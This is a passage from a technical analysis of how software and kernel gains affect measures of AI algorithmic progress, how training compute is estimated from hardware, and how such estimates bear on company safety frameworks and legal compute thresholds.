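The falling cost of matching GPT-2 is an example of a measure in dollars. Andrej Karpathy, who developed nanochat, puts the cost at about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026), a fall by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. Matching GPT-2 here means reaching the same score on CORE, an average of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

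The published details allow a three-way breakdown. Mintlify, which hosts a copy of nanochat's documentation, gives the training compute of the $73 run as 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the time as 10,949 seconds. On eight H100s, that is

4.33 × 10¹⁹ / (8 × 10,949) ≈ 494 TFLOP/s per chip,

or 50% of the BF16 peak.

The utilization estimate for GPT-2 is less certain, because OpenAI did not publish how many passes the model made through its training text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* assumes ten passes through about 10.7 billion tokens, or 107 billion tokens in total (D). With 1.5 billion parameters (N), the formula 6ND gives 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours. At their peak speed of about 420 TFLOP/s each, the devices could have performed 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, which puts utilization at about 12%.

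There is also a useful midpoint. Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) summarizes Karpathy's July 2024 reproduction of the full-sized GPT-2, which used his llm.c software and took 24 hours on eight H100s for $672. Assuming 30 billion training tokens, the breakdown is:

| | GPT-2, 2019 | llm.c, 2024 | nanochat, 2026 | Gain, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 22× |
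| Utilization | 12% | 41% | 50% | 4.2× |
| Peak TFLOP/s for $1 an hour | 53 | 283 | 330 | 6.3× |
| Cost | $43,000 | $672 | $73 | 590× |

Multiplying the three gains gives the figure in the last row. Only the 22-fold reduction in operations is algorithmic progress. The 6.3-fold gain comes from cheaper hardware, and the 4.2-fold gain is an upper estimate for kernels, compilers and everything else that affects utilization. Part of the 4.2-fold gain probably comes from moving from a cluster of 32 devices to a single server, where chips spend less time communicating.

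The split between the first two rows depends on the assumed number of passes. Epoch AI considered 12 the most likely value but put the average over all plausible values at around 20. With 20 passes, the reduction in operations would be 44-fold and the utilization gain 2.1-fold. Byrnes's figure of 2.5 for optimizations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is therefore plausible, but so is a much higher one.

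Most of the utilization gain came before July 2024. Between then and January 2026, the number of operations fell 6.5-fold, while utilization rose only 1.2-fold. This matches the speedrun, where contestants also started from well-tuned code and gained mostly by needing fewer operations.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* breaks down the cost reduction from 2019 to 2024, starting from a cost of $50,000. It attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware and 3 to fewer operations, which leaves about 2.25 for utilization and other gains. But its hardware factor mistakenly uses 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, which is the BF16 peak for sparse calculations. With the dense peak, the hardware factor falls to about 5.5, and the remainder, which is the apparent software gain, doubles to about 4.5.

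The 22-fold reduction is harder to split between data and learning algorithms. The model hardly changed from 2019 to 2024, so the 3.4-fold reduction over that period came mostly from better text and fewer repeated passes over it. The remaining 6.5-fold reduction came later, from changes to the model, the optimizer and the number of training tokens, among other things. Byrnes guessed a factor of 8 for data and 5 for learning algorithms. The two splits can't settle how much each contributed, because the 2024 reproduction matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, rather than on CORE.

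Single entries on the leaderboard can also mix different kinds of gain. The next record nanochat lists after the $73 run reduced the time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. Its description mentions FP8, but the entry also switched from a 24-layer model to a 26-layer one with fewer tokens per parameter, so the 4% saving doesn't isolate the effect of FP8. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT* describes later records in which an AI agent's architectural changes reduced the time from 2.02 to 1.65 hours. Those gains would probably also appear in a measure based on FLOP.

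### How kernel gains leak into FLOP-based estimates

Measures of algorithmic progress exclude kernel gains only if the FLOP figures are accurate. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so analysts estimate it from the number of chips, the training time, the peak throughput and an assumed utilization. If actual utilization is higher than they assume, they underestimate compute and attribute the difference to *G*.

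SemiAnalysis measured a rise in GPT-3's BF16 utilization on the H100 from 34% to 54% during 2024, which shows how large the error can be. Suppose a developer with the December 2024 software uses 10,000 H100s for 60 days to train a model that matches an older one, which took 5.54 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year earlier, and an analyst still assumes 34% utilization.

| | Actual | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|
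| Utilization | 54% | 34% |
| Training compute of the new model | 2.77 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.74 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Apparent algorithmic progress in one year | 2.0× | 3.2× |
| Time for required compute to halve | 12 months | 7.2 months |

The analyst understates compute by a factor of 54/34 ≈ 1.6 and overstates algorithmic progress by the same factor, wrongly crediting a year of gains from kernel and communication work to better learning algorithms.

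An error in assumed utilization does not distort a trend if it is the same for every model. If every model in a dataset ran at 54% and the analyst assumed 34%, each compute estimate would be too low, but the ratio between any two would be correct. Only changes in utilization bias the trend. Epoch AI estimates that utilization rises by a factor of 1.1 a year, so a fixed assumption would raise a true rate of algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year to about 3.1, an error that is small compared with the other uncertainties. Comparing two individual models is riskier, because their utilizations can easily differ by a factor of two. If the newer one is a sparse model that runs below the assumed utilization, the comparison would understate algorithmic progress.

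Ho and colleagues avoid this leak because they fit their model to parameters and tokens rather than to estimates from hardware. But their method undercounts compute for long sequences, because the formula 6*ND* leaves out attention, which takes a growing share of the operations as sequences get longer. A developer who moved all of Llama 3.1 405B's training from sequences of 8,192 tokens to 131,072 would use 1.6 times as many operations, with no change in 6*ND*, so any resulting improvement in the model would appear to have required no extra compute. This probably made little difference for 2012 to 2023, since Ho and colleagues got broadly the same results when they varied their treatment of sequence length.

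Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, causes a similar problem. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

### FlashAttention as a test case

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) try to measure the gains from individual innovations, including FlashAttention. They use the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the baseline's training compute divided by the compute an improved method needs for the same result. They treat compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so they give it a CEG of exactly 1 and separately list a "practical speedup" of 2 to 4 times. They also classify it as compute-independent, meaning it helps small and large models about equally.

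Their experiments used GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each trained for 50,000 steps:

| | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CEG of FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Training time without it | 106 minutes | 484 minutes |
| Training time with it | 83 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Speedup in training time | 1.28× | 1.51× |

The same change produces no gain when measured in FLOP but a gain of up to 51% when measured in time. The speedups for whole training runs are also well below the practical speedup of 2 to 4 times, which applies only to attention.

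The CEG of 1.06 is almost certainly noise. FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention apart from rounding, and the final losses differed by only 0.005 (3.794 against 3.799). Loss falls so slowly late in training that this difference corresponds to about 6% of the steps. A single comparison like this can't establish an algorithmic gain of a few percent, although a 28% speedup is easy to detect by timing the runs.

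Sanderson and colleagues don't apply the definition consistently to other innovations. Their CEG of 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, comes partly from iteration times and kernel speedups. Their highest figure for mixture-of-experts models, 11, comes from dividing Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million GPU-hours by DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million. Measurements like these could count better kernels and FP8 as algorithmic gains.

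In DeepSeek's case they hardly do. Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 30.84 million hours comes to about 342 TFLOP/s per chip. DeepSeek-V3's 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, at six operations per active parameter, also comes to about 342. Both runs performed the same useful work per GPU-hour, so the ratio of GPU-hours happens to be close to the ratio of operations. (It still isn't a clean estimate for mixture-of-experts, since the two models differ in many other ways, including their data.)

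### When a kernel makes another algorithm affordable

Some algorithms need fewer operations but are too slow to use until someone writes efficient kernels for them. FLOP-based measures attribute the entire gain to the algorithm.

Mixture-of-experts models are the clearest case. Suppose such a model needs half the operations of a dense model for the same performance, the figure that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, take from earlier studies. Let the dense model run at 40% utilization. For the sparse one, we can borrow the Shenzhen team's figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 11.67% before tuning and 34.22% after it. Relative to the dense model, the chip-hours are

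- before tuning: 0.5 × 40 / 11.67 ≈ 1.71;
- after tuning: 0.5 × 40 / 34.22 ≈ 0.58.

Without the kernel and communication work, the sparse design would have taken 71% more chip-hours than the dense model. With it, the design took 42% fewer. Algorithmic progress, measured in FLOP, is a factor of 2 in both cases. Splitting the gain by adding one change at a time doesn't work well, because the new kernels are useless for the dense model. Adding the kernels first gives them a factor of 1 and the design 1.71, while adding the design first gives it 0.58 and the kernels 2.93. The two changes should be reported together as a single gain of 1.71 in chip-hours, alongside the factor of 2 in FLOP.

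Long context is a similar case. According to Sanderson and colleagues, FlashAttention made sequences about four times as long feasible. At the old length, it changes only the speed. If a developer then trains on longer documents and the model improves, the improvement counts as algorithmic progress, even though it depended on the kernel. Byrnes treats innovations that made long context possible as a separate category and doesn't try to quantify them. This seems right, because no amount of extra compute would have let a model with a short context answer questions about a whole book, so there is no ratio of operations to calculate.

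New optimizers are easier to handle. Muon, which appears in many speedrun records, performs extra matrix multiplications at each update that 6*ND* doesn't include. If such an optimizer reduces the tokens needed by a third but makes each step 20% longer, the gain is 1.5 measured by 6*ND* and 1.5/1.2 = 1.25 measured in time. A better kernel that halves the overhead raises the gain in time to 1.5/1.1 ≈ 1.36. An analyst who counts the kernel's contribution on top of the full 1.5 would overstate the benefit, because the kernel only recovers part of the time lost to the optimizer's overhead.

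### The main estimates and their disputes

| Estimate | What it measures | Result | Are systems gains included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Parameters and tokens to a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7–2.8× a year | No |
| Gundlach and colleagues | FLOP to a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.1× a year at the largest scales | No |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Active parameters × steps, for single innovations | 1× to 50× each | No by definition, but some figures rely on times |
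| Anson Ho (2026) | Training compute to a fixed capability | About 10× a year | No by definition, but they can leak in |
| nanochat | Dollars to GPT-2's score | 2.5× a year | Yes, with cheaper hardware |
| nanoGPT speedrun | Minutes on eight H100s | At least 15× in 11 months | Yes |

Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, equivalent to algorithmic efficiency growing by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. They assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but those with the most compute may also have better algorithms, and the statistical model can fail to separate the effects of the two. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

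Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with older components and found that all the innovations they tested, combined, reduced the required compute by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the innovations overlap heavily. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a much larger gain, a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

They argue that most of the difference comes from switching from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, and from balancing model size and data better. The benefits of both changes grow with scale, so they replace the single multiplier with a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs *C*/*f*(*C*) operations to match the old one using *C*. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate gains of 352 times from the switch to transformers, 3.7 times from the better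 balance and 2.6 times from everything else, for a combined gain of about 3,360 times.

This makes the measured rate of algorithmic progress depend on the reference point. If developers keep training the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with 4.1 times as much compute each year, algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of a dense transformer.

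Faster kernels can also raise measured algorithmic progress indirectly, even with perfect FLOP figures, because algorithmic gains grow with compute. If 4.1 times the compute *C* raises the gain over an LSTM by a factor of 1.63, the gain grows roughly as *C*^0.35. A developer who uses a software speedup of 1.6 for a larger run then raises measured algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.6^0.35 ≈ 1.18 without changing the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues exclude FlashAttention from their measure because it saves time without changing the number of operations. But they note that systems advances make large training runs more feasible, and by their account algorithmic gains are largest in those runs.

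Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, reassessed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess is now that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.8 because it also covers post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text) and data improvements, and it refers to capabilities in general rather than to loss on a fixed text.

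Ho finds a tenfold gain per year hard to explain. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, it would compound to a million-fold gain, yet the two models are fairly similar. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both contribute, but he isn't sure they account for all of it. Faster kernels can't explain the rest, because they don't reduce the number of operations. Even measured in chip-hours, a run that started at 12% utilization could gain at most a factor of about 8. Kernels could affect the figure through errors in compute estimates, but that would account for a factor of two or so, not several orders of magnitude.

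He also doubts Gundlach and colleagues' explanation because they extrapolate from experiments below 10¹⁸ FLOP to models that used up to 10²³. Larger experiments would help but would be expensive. The dispute leaves *G* too uncertain to reveal a utilization gain of 10% a year, so an analyst can't find the effect of kernels by subtracting one estimate of algorithmic progress from another.

### A one-year ledger

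Counting each gain in only one place avoids most of these problems. The ledger below uses Epoch AI's growth rates for the inputs to training compute and the factor of 2.8 derived from Ho and colleagues' rounded halving time.

| Entry | Growth in one year |
|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× |
| Longer training | 1.53× |
| Higher peak throughput per chip | 1.41× |
| Higher utilization | 1.10× |
| **Training compute** | **4.01×** |
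| Fewer operations for the same performance | 2.8× |
| **Effective compute** | **11.2×** |

Kernels and compilers appear only in the utilization row. That entry must be the observed change in utilization between the two years' runs. The 1.57-fold speedup on the H100 during 2024 would be too high for a developer who also moved to faster chips and a larger cluster, because those changes offset part of the speedup. For lower precision, the higher peak throughput goes in the third row, the change in utilization goes in the fourth, and any loss of quality reduces the 2.8.

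Now suppose an analyst measures progress by cost instead. If the price of a chip-hour stays the same, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of

1.41 × 1.10 × 2.8 ≈ 4.34.

This figure correctly measures the fall in cost, but multiplying it by the growth in training compute counts the faster chips and higher utilization twice. The result is 4.01 × 4.34 ≈ 17.4 instead of 11.2, which is too high by a factor of 1.41 × 1.10 ≈ 1.55. Repeated over five years, the error compounds to a factor of 9.

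The cost-based multiplier applies to growth in spending. Here spending grows only through more chips and longer training, by a factor of 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 2.59, and 2.59 × 4.34 again gives 11.2. Similarly, a multiplier measured in chip-hours applies to growth in chip-hours, and only a multiplier measured in FLOP applies to growth in training compute.

Nanochat's figure of 2.5 times a year is easy to misuse like this. Spread evenly over seven years, it is the product of 1.56 from fewer operations, 1.23 from utilization and 1.30 from cheaper peak throughput. Applying the full 2.5 to growth in training compute would overstate effective compute by a factor of 1.6 each year.

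### Effective compute in company safety frameworks

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when a model needs new safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) called for tests after every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train a model without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques, and proposed to track it through measures such as loss on a test set. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) used a sixfold increase.

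Anthropic kept the factor of four in its October 2024 revision but extended the three-month interval to six months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their multiples in 2025. In their revisions, OpenAI tied testing to planned deployments and substantial increases in capability, and Google DeepMind called for regular tests of its most powerful models and additional tests after an exceptional jump in capability.

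At the ledger's growth rate of 11.2x per year, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about seven months. A faster kernel makes the next test come sooner only if the developer uses the time saved to perform more operations. A developer who trains the same model in half the time has the same effective compute as before.

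## Estimating an undisclosed model's training compute from its hardware

When a developer publishes neither a model's parameter count nor its training tokens, an outside analyst can still estimate training compute as *C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*, where *N* is the number of chips, *L* is the training duration, *H* is the peak throughput per chip and *U* is utilization. The first three are facts about the hardware, but utilization depends heavily on the software, and the analyst usually has to assume it.

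### The procedure

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes the method. In outline, the analyst has to:

1. Find the chip-time, which is the number of chips multiplied by the duration. If the developer doesn't report it, press reports or comparisons with typical runs may give a rough value.
2. Identify the chip. The developer and the year often settle this, since Google, for example, would probably have used its own TPUs of the current generation.
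3. Decide which number format the run used and look up the chip's peak for that format.
4. Assume a utilization based on comparable models from the same period, usually 30–50% for large runs.

The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported that its large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, and 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

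Even the chip-time figure for GPT-4 is secondhand. Erben and colleagues cite a report that it was trained on about 25,000 A100s, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That many A100s would need 31 days to do this much computation at peak speed, or 78 to 104 days at 30–40% utilization. The longer range is at least plausible, because large runs usually last two to four months.

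### An example with 30,000 H100s

Suppose an analyst knows that a developer trained a model on 30,000 H100s for 60 days. At the BF16 peak, the chips could have performed 1.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate then depends on the format and the utilization:

| Assumption | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 20% | 198 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| BF16, 40% | 396 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| BF16, 60% | 594 | 9.2 × 10²⁵ |
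| FP8, 20% | 396 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| FP8, 40% | 792 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

The hardware facts are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is four times the lowest.

The last row needs care because FP8 doubles the peak but usually makes training only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. A run that would reach 40% utilization in BF16 would therefore reach about 26–32% in FP8, which gives 8 to 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An analyst who switches to the FP8 peak without lowering the utilization will probably overestimate the compute. Some benchmarks have reached 40% in FP8, but Llama 4 reached only 20%.

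The hardware sets an upper limit of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cluster's capacity at the FP8 peak, which even perfect software could not have exceeded. There is no matching lower limit, because chips can sit idle.

The importance of utilization depends on how well the analyst knows the chip-time. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, treat chip-hours as uncertain by about a factor of 3. A utilization between 20% and 60% is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either side of 35%. If the two errors are independent and both ranges are equally likely to contain the true value, the combined factor is

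exp(√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.73)²)) ≈ 3.4.

Software adds little to the uncertainty in a compute estimate when the chip-hours are a rough guess, but utilization and number format account for nearly all of it when the number of chips and the training dates are reliable.

### Comparison with counting operations

In a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues compare the hardware method with the parameter-based formula, 6*ND*. They put typical utilization at 20–60% and report that the two methods agree within a factor of two, even when the analyst has to guess some inputs. Both figures come from a 2022 analysis, which predates large FP8 runs and models such as DeepSeek-V3. Erben and colleagues also plot the two methods' estimates for models in Epoch AI's database, which agree well. But this comparison includes only models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both methods,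 so it is weaker evidence about secretive developers.

They recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works whatever training technique the developer used, and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. Cloud companies could also confirm roughly how many chips a customer had. The method's two main weaknesses are that it misses computation on chips the developer doesn't control, such as when the developer uses another company's model over the internet, and that it can't separate two jobs that share a chip.

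Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it has enough information, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilization. The two recommendations are compatible because a regulator, unlike an outsider, can ask the developer for its measured utilization.

Erben and colleagues also warn that both methods only approximate the true count, because drivers, compilers and the chips' instruction sets can affect it. They suggest that regulators allow a margin of error. For example, a compiler might recompute some values to save memory, so the chips would perform more operations than 6*ND* implies. This effect is normally far smaller than the error from assuming the wrong utilization.

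The hardware method can be tested on training runs with published details. The table compares hardware estimates, calculated at 40% utilization in BF16, with estimates based on six operations per active parameter per token.

| Run | Chip-time | Hardware estimate (FLOP) | Counted operations (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100-hours | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |
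| DeepSeek-V3, one day | 2,048 H800s | 7.0 × 10²² | 6.1 × 10²² | 1.2 |
| Beam, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 |

The method works well for the first two runs but gives three times the correct figure for Beam. Even assuming 20% utilization, the bottom of the 20–60% range, would give 1.6 times the correct figure. Beam's steady utilization was only 21%, and Reflection also lost time to restarts and used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Llama 3 is a poor guide to such losses, since Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced its utilization by only about 1%.

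### Narrowing the range

The run is best compared with similar runs in useful TFLOP/s per chip, because this doesn't require knowing its number format. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged about 342 TFLOP/s, the first in BF16 and the second in FP8. Llama 4 reached 390 in FP8, and Llama 3's best large-scale figure was about 406. If the 30,000 H100s performed similarly, the run used between 5.3 and 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is much narrower than the fourfold range, but it is based on only two developers, Meta and DeepSeek, both of which publish their methods.

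The comparison should also use the same kind of chip. H800s have the same peak FLOP/s as H100s but slower connections between chips. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining on H800s, which is below Epoch AI's usual range.

Partial information about the model can rule out some combinations. Suppose a leak suggests the model trained on the 30,000 H100s has 400 billion active parameters. The BF16 estimates would then imply 13 to 38 trillion training tokens, and FP8 at 40% would imply 51 trillion. Llama 3 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and Beam on 23.8 trillion, so the highest estimate would need an unusually large dataset or many passes over a smaller one.

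Analysts can also combine independent estimates by taking their geometric mean. If an estimate from hardware is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one from guessed parameter and token counts is 3 × 10²⁵, each within a factor of 3, the geometric mean is 4.2 × 10²⁵. Its uncertainty is a factor of 3^(1/√2) ≈ 2.2 if the errors are unrelated.

Erben and colleagues suggest electricity use as a further check. It is better evidence of chip-hours than of utilization, because a chip waiting for data uses nearly as much power as a busy one.

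### Confidence labels and benchmark scores

Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence labels, which represent 90% intervals:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

An estimate can still be "Confident" if utilization is the only unknown, because the usual range of 30–50% is narrow. The 30,000-chip example would also qualify, since every estimate in its table is within a factor of two of 6.2 × 10²⁵. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's matrix units. These unknowns could change the estimate by a factor of four, so Epoch AI rates it "Likely". The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative", because the information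 about both its hardware and its training time comes from secondhand reports.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of models whose compute is known. It then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. This method gave estimates of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o.

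Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with a known value of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴, compared with 1.0 × 10²⁴.

A model's scores don't depend on how quickly the chips trained it, so kernels don't affect this method, and it is a useful check on an assumed utilization. But better algorithms and data make a newer model look as though it used more compute than it did. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It does not apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how long they run before answering. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it combined benchmark and hardware estimates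 to reach 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model generates answers, called rollouts, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating rollouts uses the chips very inefficiently. The model produces each answer one token at a time, so the chips spend most of their time reading parameters and earlier results from memory. Answers also vary in length, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the longest answer to finish.

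*History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 32-billion-parameter models. With answers of up to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. With limits of 32,000 or more, they took over 95%. In one step, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. *RollPacker* (2025) reports a lower share, about 70%, for a 14-billion-parameter model.

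Yet rollouts account for only a small share of the operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter for each generated token, six for the parameter update, and two more if a fixed reference model also processes the answers. The total is eight or ten. Without a reference model, if rollouts take a share *r* of the time and updates run at utilization *u*, overall utilization is

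*U* = (8/6) × *u* × (1 − *r*).

With updates at 40%, this gives:

| Share of time spent on rollouts | Overall utilization |
|---|---|
| 70% | 16% |
| 84% | 8.5% |
| 91% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 2.7% |

Denain and Wu assume 5–20% for RL in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. Both ranges are well below the one for pretraining, and the measured time shares are consistent with parts of each RL range.

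Published utilization figures for RL may leave out the slow part of the run. *Planner-R1* (2025) points out that VERL, a widely used RL framework, reports an MFU that covers only the parameter updates. Multiplying that MFU by the run's full duration would greatly overestimate compute. *Thomson* uses 35% and 56% for its RL stages, several times higher than the calculation above suggests. If those rates describe only the updates, its RL compute figure is too high. It also applies the same rates to 32 separate chips that ran a model for scoring answers, although scoring usually has much lower utilization than training.

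The compute estimate for Beam's RL stage depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Reflection ran RL on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, which would be 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at peak BF16 throughput. The stage would have used 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization, about seven times as much as pretraining, but only 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 1%, about a sixth as much as pretraining.

The number of rollouts helps to choose between these. Reflection generated over 100 million. If they averaged 50,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), at eight operations per active parameter per token they would take 9.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.6% of the chips' capacity. An average of 150,000 tokens would raise this to about 5%. Both figures leave out attention, which could add a lot in long rollouts, but 40% is still very unlikely.

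### Research and whole fleets

Analysts sometimes know how many chips a company has but not how many it used for a particular model. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3% over slightly later periods. Treating all of a company's research chips as one training run would therefore overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of at least 4 to 10, depending on the company.

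The rest of the fleet also tends to have lower utilization, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending shown above. Cottier and colleagues' estimate is lower, with total development compute 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, but they scaled up from the development of individual models such as GPT-3 and OPT-175B rather than from a company's whole research budget.

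### If the largest developers have better kernels

Most utilization assumptions come from developers' published technical reports. If the best-funded laboratories have faster kernels that they keep private, those assumptions will be too low for the largest training runs. Grok-3, for example, has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's list from around mid-2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That estimate relies on training time, hardware and company statements, so any error in the assumed utilization would change it proportionally.

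Averaging over many models doesn't remove an error they all share. Denain and Wu allow for this in their simulation by applying each utilization they draw to every model. Underestimating utilization at the largest laboratories would also make those laboratories' algorithms look more efficient than they are.

For a given number format, the error from assuming the wrong utilization is limited. If a private system reached 54% when the analyst assumed 40%, the 30,000-chip estimate would rise from 6.2 to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of 1.35. Even the 74% ceiling that Pedersen and colleagues measured on an H100 would raise it by a factor of only 1.85. A private low-precision recipe could cause a larger error. NVIDIA's benchmark of Llama 3.1 405B on GB200s reached about 28% of the 4-bit peak, or 2,800 TFLOP/s. An analyst who assumed 40% utilization in BF16 would expect 1,000 TFLOP/s and underestimate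 compute by a factor of 2.8.

Some evidence suggests that private software is faster than public software. NVIDIA's engineers trained GPT-3 in FP8 about 1.2 times as fast in June 2024 as the company's public software did that December. ByteDance reached 55% utilization on 12,288 GPUs, which shows that a large cluster can do considerably better than Llama 3's 41%. However, ByteDance's result was measured on a modified model, and it is published, so it isn't direct evidence about private software.

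Other evidence suggests lower MFU. The Information reports that an internal memo at xAI, which had around 500,000 NVIDIA chips, put the company's MFU at about 11%. A researcher at a rival company called that very low but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%. The 11% may be an average over the whole fleet, including research, in which case it is weak evidence about xAI's best training run. The researcher's remark is more relevant, although the researcher is anonymous and didn't specify the number format.

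Direct measurements from closed laboratories are too scarce to settle the question. For a dense model in a known format, it seems plausible that assuming 40% underestimates compute by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4. For a large sparse model, Beam's result suggests that the same assumption is more likely to overestimate compute, and by a larger factor.

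## What software speedups do to legal compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. A faster kernel doesn't change the number of operations used to train a model, so it can't move that model across a legal threshold. But it reduces the time and money a developer needs to reach the threshold, and it can make a regulator's estimate of operations wrong if that estimate is based on hardware.

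### The thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Above it, the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

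California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same number and wording, according to the legal alerts *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

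| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| Commission guidelines, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

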